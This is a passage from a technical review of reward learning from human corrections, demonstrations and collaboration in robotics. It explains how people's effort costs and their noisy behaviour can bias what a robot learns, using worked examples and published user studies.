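*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a fixed cost instead. In its model, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and tend to intervene if the gain is larger than a cost, c, which depends on how much effort stepping in takes. The decision is noisy, so people intervene half the time when the gain exactly equals c.

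This makes it possible to learn from inaction, but how much can be learned depends on c. Suppose the robot is either doing well, so that Lena would gain nothing by stepping in, or making a mistake that she could correct for a gain of 2. If c is 1, she would stay out 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, so her inaction is about five times as likely when the robot is doing well. If c is 3, the figures are nearly 100% and 84%, so her inaction is hardly any evidence that the robot is doing well. A learner that set c too low would conclude that she approved of the robot's behaviour when she was only reluctant to get up.

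Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand. In their simulations, they adjusted it so that the person intervened less than 30% of the time. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, adapted their model to real corrections and estimated c along with the person's values. But an estimated c can reflect anything that makes people intervene less, including trust in the robot or slow reactions.

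When people correct a robot depends a good deal on what they expect of it, according to an experiment with 60 people by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Participants watched a robot arm place 64 shapes into holes of matching colours and could correct it at any time. Half of them had a good robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of the trials without help, and the other half had a bad one, which would have succeeded in only 25%. People failed to correct 11% of the bad robot's mistakes but only 3% of the good robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the trials where the good robot would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the bad one.

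People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. If they had been getting tired of pushing the bad robot, which needed three times as many corrections as the good one, we would expect them to have missed more in the second half. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

The same experiment tested whether people trade precision against physical effort when they correct a robot, as the λ term assumes. Corrections that took more force tended to end closer to the target, which Wang and colleagues regard as support for the assumption. But the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the six combinations of robot skill and movement style, and only two were clearly above zero. This is weak support, and it makes force a poor indicator of how carefully a person was aiming.

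People also take the robot's recent behaviour into account. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people intervened. They tended to step in after its progress had stalled or reversed. They may have waited to avoid an unnecessary correction, but they may also have needed that long to notice a problem. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) likewise predicted interventions better from seven features of the robot's motion than from a Boltzmann measure of efficiency alone. None of the seven features measured how hard it was to push the arm.

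### Learning without interpreting the force

One way to avoid the problem of λ is to ignore how hard people push. Wang's 2026 method, tested on 876 corrections from 120 people, assumes only that the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, not that it is ideal. This caution seems justified, because people don't always want a robot to move the way they do. ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* reports that people who demonstrated household tasks on a robot arm wanted it to move much more smoothly than in their demonstrations.

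Wang also compares moments before the correction, assuming that the person thought the robot's behaviour had been getting worse. The comparisons between paths were especially useful for working out the person's goal, and the comparisons between earlier moments for predicting when the person would step in. A drawback of this approach is that it no longer uses the force of a push as evidence of how strongly the person feels.

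People can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings instead of its path. When Lena pushes the arm away from a laptop, she also makes the path longer and changes the arm's posture, and any of these could have been her aim. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that she instead move the laptop in a virtual scene while the robot repeats the same motion.

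In one test, a cup that did not matter stood next to the laptop. None of the models learned from corrections to the robot's path that only the laptop mattered, but one did when the laptop moved and the cup stayed in place. The researchers generated the examples themselves and have not yet tried the method with users.

For future work, Ngui and colleagues also suggest learning how much a preference matters relative to the penalty for moving from edits that stop at the boundary of what a person finds acceptable. A dislike of effort could even help here. If Lena wants to do as little as possible, she will move the laptop just far enough that the robot's path stops bothering her, which gives the learner the boundary it needs.

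## Wasted effort as a sign that the robot has missed the point

The learning rules in the previous section interpret every push in terms of features the robot already has. Suppose Lena's robot measures how high the mug is above the table but not how close it comes to her. If she pushes the mug away from her lap and it drops a little, the robot wrongly infers that she wants it lower. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use people's dislike of effort to detect such mistakes. A light push straight down would have lowered the mug just as much. Since Lena pushed much harder than that, she probably wanted something else.

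### Estimating β from excess force

Their model of corrections keeps the reward with Lena's squared force subtracted, but the robot now estimates β instead of fixing it at 1. The model assumes that she first decides how the known features should change and then chooses a push that changes them in that way. All pushes with the same effect on those features have the same task reward, so the task reward cancels and only effort distinguishes them:

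P(u | effect, β) ∝ exp(−βλ‖u‖²)

Here u is her push. Let u* be the smallest push with the same effect, and k the number of force dimensions. Laplace's method, applied around u*, gives

P ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

A higher β increases the first factor, because it concentrates the probability on pushes close to u*. It reduces the second factor if she used more force than necessary. The best estimate balances the two. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope with respect to β to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), so

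β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, β̂ is 2 divided by the excess. The table compares two pushes when the robot's only feature is height.

| Lena's push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | Excess | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units down, 0.32 sideways | 4.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2 units down, 2 sideways | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The robot can explain the first push as an attempt to lower the mug. Half of the second push went sideways, which does not change the mug's height.

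The task reward cancels out of the estimate of β, just as the effort penalty cancelled out of the estimate of θ in the previous section. The robot can therefore judge whether its features explain a push before it knows how much Lena cares about each feature.

### How a low β̂ shrinks the update

A β̂ of 0.5 means little by itself, because halving λ would double it. Bobu and colleagues therefore ran a calibration study in which 12 people pushed a robot arm for an assigned purpose, such as keeping the cup upright. The researchers then calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. β̂ was close to zero when the feature was missing, and higher but more varied when it was present (p = 0.0017).

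From these data, the robot works out w, the probability that a new push concerns a feature it has. (The calculation also takes into account how much the features changed.) It multiplies the usual update by w:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α·w·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

In the previous section's example, a push raised the weight on closeness to the table from 0.10 to 0.30. With w at 0.9, the new weight would be 0.28, and with w at 0.1, it would be only 0.12. In the second case, the robot still hasn't learned what Lena wanted, but it has mostly avoided learning something false. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could then ask her or switch to a richer set of features.

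Another 12 people tested the method by correcting an arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. For each fault, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants did every task with a fixed β and with an estimated one, without knowing how either method worked.

| Effect of estimating β | Arm has the feature | Arm lacks the feature |
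|---|---|---|
| Final distance from the desired behaviour | no difference (p = 0.999) | smaller (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | no significant difference (p = 0.16) | less far (p = 0.0025) |

Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not think the robot completed or understood the task better, which is reasonable, since the method only limits unintended learning. The researchers kept the objects in the same places throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the calibration would work in another kitchen.

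### Full demonstrations leave effort out

When a person guides the arm through a whole task, Bobu and colleagues drop the effort term because they assume that demonstrators care only about the path. A low β then means that the path is far from the best one under any weighting of the known features, regardless of how much effort it took.

The robot used three features: efficiency (measured by squared speed), closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 computed paths. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table in four situations.

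| Instruction | Robot has the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body | no | low β for every combination of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | no | some paths also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | single demonstrations could be unclear, but all 12 together gave the right weights |

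In the last situation, the best path by the robot's measure lowered the cup to table height immediately and then moved it sideways. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural. The model could not represent that reason, so it treated the difference as noise.

A demonstrator who avoids effort creates a harder problem. Suppose Lena guides a heavy arm past a laptop, and her choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

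| Path | Value of the extra distance | Lena's effort | Net value | How often she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Small detour | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Wide detour | 5 | 4 | 1 | 24% |

If the robot's only feature is the value of the extra distance, no weight on that feature makes the small detour her preferred choice. The best-fitting β drops to about 0.14, so the robot can tell that its model is missing something. The missing feature is her effort, which the robot should not add to its own reward.

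If the robot also has an efficiency feature that happens to rise and fall with her effort, a preference for efficiency explains her choices perfectly, and β returns to 1. The robot will copy the small detour with full confidence, although a robot with a tenth of her effort cost would do better with the wide one (4.6 against 2.9). The test for missing features cannot detect this inherited laziness, because the robot has a feature that fits her choices.

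### Other reasons for pushing too hard

Excess force doesn't always have a purpose. Lena may push at an angle because she is clumsy or has to reach across the table. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

People also push on robots without meaning to. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (Edraki, Serré and colleagues, 2026), 59 people held a handle that a robot moved around an ellipse. They were told to follow it without pushing or dragging, but they exerted force anyway. In the first experiment, the forces were higher when the robot moved at constant speed than when it slowed down in the curves, as a human hand does. Over three days of practice, people learned to reduce their force at unnatural speeds only if they saw a live display of it.

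A robot that moves at constant speed could therefore measure a good deal of excess force from someone who doesn't want to change anything. The experiment doesn't test corrections directly, because the robot was too stiff for pushes to alter its path much. Each person's pattern of force was quite repeatable from lap to lap, so a robot might be able to partly solve the problem by learning someone's usual force and subtracting it.

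If λ is wrong by the same factor for everyone, the error cancels because the calibration uses the same λ, but differences in how much people mind effort still affect β̂. If Lena minds effort half as much as the people in the calibration study, the model predicts twice as much excess force from her. Her β̂ will then be about half of theirs, even when she wants something the robot understands.

Fatigue can raise or lower β̂. It may make Lena less accurate, which adds excess force, but it may also make her push more gently. If she halves the force of the diagonal push in the first table, the excess falls from 4 to 1 and β̂ rises from 0.5 to 2, so the robot treats the push as more reliable even though it is just as badly aimed.

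Even a perfectly aimed push can look wasteful, because Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each feature. They do this because people often change several features by accident. Suppose the robot has features for both the table and the laptop, and Lena pushes diagonally to lower the mug and move it away from the laptop. A push straight down would have achieved the first aim with less effort, and a sideways push the second, so β̂ is 0.5 for both features although neither is missing. Calculating a single β̂ for all features would avoid this, but once the robot has as many independent features as there are force dimensions, only one push produces exactly the observed effect. The excess effort is then always zero, so the robot can never detect a missing feature.

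The robot's own movement may matter too. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between force and precision in people's corrections. With a bad robot, the link was weaker when the robot exaggerated its movements to show where it was heading than when it took an efficient path (p = 0.0075).

These objections are more serious for diagnosis than for learning. Whether Lena was clumsy or had a hidden purpose, a badly aimed push is weak evidence about the table, so the robot should learn little from it. If she was only clumsy, she can push again, though this means more work for people who have trouble pushing accurately. A robot that took every low β̂ as proof of a missing feature would also keep asking these people what else they wanted.

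### A separate β for each type of feedback

A robot can use force to judge how reliable a person's feedback is only if the person pushes something. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration method also works for demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and stop commands. They fit β separately for each type of feedback because giving a demonstration can be much harder than answering a question.

Their user study made this difference large. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a dot across a grid of coloured squares. The game advanced six steps a second, and the dot kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. When comparing two finished paths, they could take as long as they liked. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on a fifth.

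| Feedback | Effect of fitting β instead of assuming 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better inference (p = 0.02) |
| Comparisons | no significant difference (p = 0.34) |
| Learner chooses which to ask for | better inference (p = 0.0001) |

The results are only suggestive because the study had just seven participants. All seven gave demonstrations before making comparisons, so practice may have made the comparisons more reliable.

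Fitting β helps because overestimating it is so harmful. Suppose one path is worth 2 units more than another and Lena picks the worse one by mistake. If the learner assumes that β is 1, it treats her mistake as evidence for the reversed preference by a ratio of e², or about 7 to 1. If it assumes 0.1, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. In the simulations, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming one that was too low, so Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

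β also affects what a learner should ask. One might expect a demonstration to be the most informative type of feedback, since it is a choice among all possible paths. That was true in the simulations when people were reliable. When they were unreliable, comparisons told the learner more, because it could choose two paths whose difference mattered and leave out the many uninformative ones. A learner that overestimates β for demonstrations will therefore ask for too many of them, and then trust them too much.

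Fitting β also reduced regret when Ghosal and colleagues gave their simulated short-sighted people a second bias, a fixation on the most intense moment of an experience. Average regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner used an exact model of the biases.

### What fitting β cannot repair

A steady bias towards less work, like Marta's dislike of the hill, is not random error. Suppose a researcher calibrates β on Lena's demonstrations with the heavy arm and gives the learner the values of the three paths, which are 0, 3 and 5. She mostly takes the small detour, and the fitted β is again about 0.14. The learner will then give her demonstrations little weight. If it can also use her comparisons of paths that the robot carries out, those comparisons will favour the wide detour and can outweigh the demonstrations.

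If the learner has only demonstrations and gives each path its own unknown value, a low β delays the mistake but makes it larger once there is enough data. Lena takes the small detour e times as often as the wide one, so the log odds are 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, the difference in value is the log odds divided by β. With β at 1, the learner would eventually conclude that the small detour is 1 unit better, when the wide detour is actually 2 units better. With β at 0.14, it would conclude that the small detour is about 7 units better.

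The calibration data are enough to fit an effort weight together with β. Because the task reward is known, Lena's departures from the best path show both how often she falls short and in which direction. Given the relative efforts of 0, 1 and 4, the learner can recover the true value of 1 for both parameters, much as the paid parcel revealed Pavel's effort cost. Ghosal and colleagues fit only β, so their method treats such a pattern as noise. Their study could not have tested an effort weight, since pressing arrow keys is hardly tiring and the main difficulty was speed.

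### Varying β by feature and by question

Using a separate β for each type of feedback has not become standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses one β in its models of demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections, while *MAVRL* (2026) simulates demonstrations and preferences with separate values.

The advice to err on the low side when choosing β has held up, but mainly for small amounts of data. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested right and wrong values of β, the expert's assumed reliability, in simple grid worlds with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The method worked best with few demonstrations when β was deliberately set too low, but using the true value mattered more as the data increased.

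β can also vary from one answer to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers. It lowers β for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely to distort the choice. This has the same limit as before. If someone prefers short answers only because long ones are tiring to read, a lower β makes each choice count for less, but every choice still favours short answers.

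Wang's method for learning from corrections ignores force, but it still describes paths using features the designer chose, so it could also misinterpret a push whose purpose those features don't capture.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, bring the two approaches together by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

A low β for a feature means the demonstrator paid little attention to it, perhaps because the task was mentally demanding or physically difficult. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so the robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether someone doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then gives those features a high β in the new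 demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned. Much of the advantage came from the weighting, because the differences were no longer significant with the same weights in all three conditions. Still, the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to.

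This method is better suited to lapses of attention than to a steady avoidance of effort. If Lena takes the same small detour almost every time, her distance from the laptop hardly varies, so the robot will conclude that she was paying attention to the laptop and won't ask about it. Asking wouldn't make the arm any lighter, either, and participants in the study reported about the same workload whether or not the robot named a feature. To find out whether she would like a wider detour, the robot could take one itself and ask her which path she prefers.

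## Splitting the reward between the task and the person

Lena's demonstrations alone can't show why she always takes the same small detour past the laptop, but comparing them with other people's might. If a stronger person guides the same heavy arm along a wider detour, the difference between their paths probably comes from the people, and what the paths share may come from the task. A learner that compares people doesn't need a formula for effort, unlike the robot arm that subtracts squared force.

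*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to people who do one task in different styles. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net and others wait for mistakes. Pooling their matches mixes style with goal in the learned reward, while learning from each style separately leaves less data for each and still doesn't show which part of the reward is the goal.

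### A shared reward and a personal reward

The model gives each style i the reward

R_i = R_task + α_i·P_i

R_task is the same for every style, P_i is specific to style i, and α_i is a weight the designer sets in advance. Separate neural networks represent R_task and each P_i.

The method trains these networks together with a policy for each style. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a discriminator tries to tell human moves from the robot's. For each style in turn, the learner repeats these steps:

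1. It runs its current policy for the style and records the robot's moves.
2. It draws the same number of human demonstrations in that style.
3. It adjusts R_task and P_i so that the discriminator separates the two sets better.
4. It scores the robot's moves with R_i and changes the policy to score higher.

The discriminator's estimate that a human made a move is

D = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + π)

where π is the probability that the robot's policy makes the same move. If the move has a reward of 0 and the robot makes it 25% of the time, D is 1/1.25, or 80%. Once the robot imitates people perfectly, D is 50% for every move, so exp(R_i) equals π. The reward of a move is then the logarithm of how often people make it, as in the extreme case that Rawat and Rust describe, so it includes any avoidance of heavy work.

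Without a further constraint, the learner could set R_task to zero and put all of the reward into the personal parts. Chen and colleagues therefore penalize the size of each P_i, weighted by α_i. They don't penalize R_task, so the learner does best by moving whatever the styles have in common into R_task. They justify the penalty by assuming that experts put the task ahead of their style, so every demonstration is nearly optimal for the task and the personal parts should be small.

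### Pendulums, hoppers and table tennis

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated tasks with known rewards. The table gives the correlation between the learned task reward and the true one.

| Task | Styles | Reward distillation | Ordinary AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum on a moving cart | 20 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Move a one-legged hopper forward | 2 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

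The personal parts were less accurate but still informative. For the pendulum, their average correlation with the true style rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when AIRL learned each style separately (p = 0.043, one-sided). The shared reward was highest when the pendulum stood nearly upright, while one personal reward was higher when it leaned left and another when it leaned right.

These tests suited the method because programs produced the demonstrations by maximising the task reward plus a bonus for differing from one another. The data therefore matched the model's assumptions, and the bonus made the styles less likely to share a bias. The standard reward for the hopper also subtracts a penalty for strong actions, which is a simple effort cost. Chen and colleagues used only forward speed as the task reward, so the test could not show whether the method would assign an effort cost common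 to both styles to the task or to the person.

In the table tennis experiment, ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return balls from a feeder. Each student watched a video of three strokes (push, slice and topspin), then demonstrated each one forehand and backhand. The researchers kept a recording only if the ball landed on the opponent's side and the movement resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%.

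Nobody knows the true reward for a table tennis stroke, so the researchers checked the learned shared reward indirectly. Successful demonstrations scored 1.476 on average. When the researchers edited the same recordings so that the returns appeared to fail, the average fell to 1.284 (p < 0.05), so the shared reward at least partly reflects success at returning the ball.

The experiment provides less evidence about differences between people, because the researchers assigned the strokes and gave the learner the stroke label for each recording. Each P_i therefore describes a stroke, not a person. If all ten students swung gently because the arm was heavy, the gentle swing would appear in every style and become part of R_task.

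### Three flatmates and a fridge

Suppose a robot learns housework from three flatmates, Ines, Jakub and Tomas. Washing the pans is worth 5 units to each of them, and so is cleaning behind the fridge, which they would have to move. A job left undone is worth 0. The robot has observed them enough to determine each person's total, R − C, for both jobs, and it treats each person as a separate style with α_i = 1.

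| | Pans | Behind the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| True task reward | 5 | 5 |
| Effort for Ines, Jakub, Tomas | 1, 3, 5 | 8, 8, 8 |
| R − C | 4, 2, 0 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Learned shared part | 2 | −3 |
| Learned personal parts | +2, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 0 |

Many splits would reproduce the totals for the pans. The true split has a shared part of 5 and personal parts of −1, −3 and −5, whose sizes add up to 9. With a shared part of 2, the sizes of the personal parts add up to 4, so this split gets a smaller penalty than the true one.

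The differences in effort do end up in the personal parts, as intended, but the average effort of 3 remains in the shared part:

learned shared part = R − average effort

learned personal part = average effort − this person's effort

This holds exactly if the penalty squares the personal parts. If it sums their absolute values instead, the median effort replaces the average, which makes no difference here.

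Suppose either job takes the robot 0.5 units of effort. It will still wash the pans, because 2 − 0.5 is positive, but it will never clean behind the fridge, although that would be worth 4.5. This is inherited laziness again, and it is harder to notice than in Pavel's case. The learner has a term for personal quirks, but it is zero because all three people agree.

Adding more flatmates like these would not help. Suppose instead that a friend who moves furniture for a living comes to stay. Moving the fridge takes him only 1 unit of effort, so he cleans behind it, and his total is 4. The average of the four totals is then −1.25, so the robot still doesn't clean there.

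The friend's behaviour is useful if someone also measures exertion. If he exerts himself an eighth as much as the others, a straight line through his total of 4 and their total of −3 gives the true task reward, 5, at zero exertion. This works only if he minds exertion and cares about the dust as much as they do.

A designer could also forbid positive personal parts, reasoning that effort can only lower a reward. The split with the smallest personal parts would then set each job's shared part to the highest total anyone has for it. Once the friend arrives, that is 4 for both jobs, if Ines still finds the pans easiest. The shared part would still be too low by the effort of whoever finds the job easiest. But if the friend moved the fridge because he enjoys showing off his strength, the split would count his enjoyment as part of the task.

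The fridge example also violates the assumption that demonstrators put the task first, since the flatmates' effort of 8 is greater than the task reward of 5. In the table tennis experiment, the researchers enforced this assumption by discarding failed returns. The method is therefore better suited to differences in how people do a job than to jobs that nobody does.

### Other work on what demonstrators share

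A grid-world experiment produced a similar error. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates rules that bind everyone from individual tastes. Two simulated walkers crossed a 36-square grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. The method bans a square if no walker visited it and the ban makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable.

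It correctly banned the water, but it also banned ordinary squares that neither walker had a reason to visit. According to the paper, if the threshold for a ban is too low, the method bans squares that people merely dislike. In 50 repeated tests, it wrongly banned only about 2% of the permitted squares on average. For the flatmates' robot, though, a ban would be worse than a low reward, because no instruction about dust could outweigh it.

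Stating a limit on how much reward each flatmate gives up, as in Kim and colleagues' method, would avoid this false certainty about the fridge. The task reward could still be negative, as with Pavel's train.

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) builds on reward distillation but doesn't need anyone to label the styles. The method takes demonstrations one at a time and adds a new style only when a mixture of existing ones fits badly. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one for the pendulum, but only 0.61 and 0.58 for two harder tasks. On those harder tasks, policies from the original distillation method also scored lower than policies from ordinary AIRL, so adding a shared part to the reward does not always help.

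This time, 28 people demonstrated the table tennis stroke they preferred. They rated the robot's best mixture of known strokes higher than a policy trained from scratch, both for playing well and for matching their style. The paper acknowledges that the task reward will be biased if the first demonstrations are too similar, and suggests starting with a representative set. That may not be enough to separate out effort, because most people would rather not move a fridge, so the learner needs a demonstration from someone unusual, like the furniture mover.

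The 2020 distillation paper left human suboptimality to future work, but suggested that people who settle for a good-enough solution might be following a personal addition to the task reward, much like P_i. In the follow-up, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) instead learn a reward and a policy from imperfect demonstrations, then replace more and more of the policy's actions with random ones. They fit a curve to how the score falls as randomness increases, and train a new reward to match it. A robot that maximises the new reward can outperform its teacher. In table tennis, its returns were 32% faster than the user's and had 40% more topspin.

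This probably works for a stroke because random movements weaken it, so the trend points towards a stronger one. With the fridge, the trend would point the wrong way. The first learned reward would already penalise moving the fridge, and a robot acting at random would move it more often than the flatmates do. The new reward would therefore treat moving it as a sign of poor performance.

### Two linked rewards for shared work

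A robot that works alongside someone can learn from that person's share of the job. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot make pizzas together. The robot passes ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. The model has one reward for each of them:

R_H = goal_H + γ·w·φ_H

R_R = goal_R + γ·w·φ_R

R_H drives the person's behaviour. R_R describes how the person wants the robot to behave, so it is neither the task reward alone nor a measure of the robot's own costs. The goal terms reward each partner's progress towards the right pizza, and φ_H and φ_R describe features of their actions. The two rewards share the preference weights w, and γ sets how much preferences count relative to the goal.

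Because of this link, the robot can learn how to act by watching the person act. If Lena puts cheese on the pizza before sauce, the robot infers that it should pass her the cheese first. It models her as making a Boltzmann choice among the actions open to her at that moment. She can also press a button to approve or reject what the robot has just done, and the robot estimates w from both her actions and her button presses.

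The link requires that the robot know the goal reward and which features might matter, and that the two partners keep fixed roles. The person's preferences must also not conflict with the goal, and must apply to both partners' actions in the same way.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.15 with both kinds of evidence, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The error was higher when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions.

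The researchers then had 21 people each make three pizzas with a real robot. Participants chose a preference from a list beforehand, and the researchers used a practice pizza to fit β for each person. The last column shows how often a robot using the learned weights would have acted against the chosen preference.

| Evidence | Error in the weights | Conflicting robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | 0.85 | 36% |
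| Actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |

The three did not differ significantly in overall error (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. Actions alone did about as well as both kinds of evidence together. This suggests that watching people work is useful, but it doesn't suggest that the buttons add much. The researchers estimated the weights afterwards from recordings, so the study doesn't show whether people would enjoy working with a robot that adapts to them.

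The model does not include human effort. Six of its eight preference features concern the order of ingredients, and the other two concern how many may be on the shared workspace at once. A designer who added effort would need to be careful with the shared weights. Suppose Lena and the robot can each fetch either tinned tomatoes or a heavy crate of fresh ones. Fresh tomatoes improve the pizza by 2 units, but lifting the crate takes Lena 3 units of effort, so with β = 1 and γ = 1 she chooses the crate only 27% of the time.

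If "lifts the crate" is a feature for both partners, the robot infers a weight of −3 and avoids the crate too, although lifting it would take the robot only 0.3 units. The designer can set the feature to zero for the robot's actions, so that the weight affects only R_H. The robot then values fetching the crate at 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The weight is identifiable because the robot is given the value of fresh tomatoes, just as Felso's method was given the money in the web. The robot should still count Lena's effort if she has to lift the crate again after the robot puts it down.

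The buttons could reveal whether the designer has made this mistake. Lena's own choices imply a weight of −3 for lifting the crate, but if she approves whenever the robot brings it, her button presses imply a weight closer to 0. The method would average out this conflict because it fits one set of weights to both kinds of evidence. Estimating the weights separately would show that she objects to lifting the crate herself but not to the robot lifting it.

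### Keeping the person's preferences with the person

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, model each partner's preferences separately. Their team reward is the sum of a task reward, a human reward for the person's actions, and a robot reward for the robot's actions. The robot knows the task reward and its own reward, and has to infer the human reward.

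Pavel's train shows why this split suits effort. Because Pavel dislikes shelving the train, the team gets −3 if he does it and 4.2 if the robot does. A robot that maximises the sum therefore takes over the job.

Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated clean-up task with three kinds of object, where the person and the robot had to lift the heavy ones together. When the simulated person always made the best choice and behaved roughly as the robot expected, the team performed optimally after the early rounds. When the person chose actions to teach the robot, a method designed for that behaviour did better. The only test with real people was a small pilot study.

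| | Reward distillation | Linked rewards | Separate human and robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | several people or styles doing one task | one person's actions in shared work, plus button presses | one person's actions in shared work |
| Known in advance | which demonstrations share a style | goal reward, relevant features, roles | task reward and robot reward |
| Assumption behind the split | what demonstrators share belongs to the task | the same preferences apply to both partners | the person's preferences concern only their own actions |
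| Where an effort cost goes | the common part goes to the robot | to the robot, if the feature covers both partners | it stays with the person |

Only reward distillation is meant to learn the value of the task. The two collaborative methods are given that value, so they could measure effort against it. Neither could be used to infer from the flatmates' behaviour alone that cleaning behind the fridge is worth 5. But the robot could clean there once and let each flatmate press a button to approve or reject the result.
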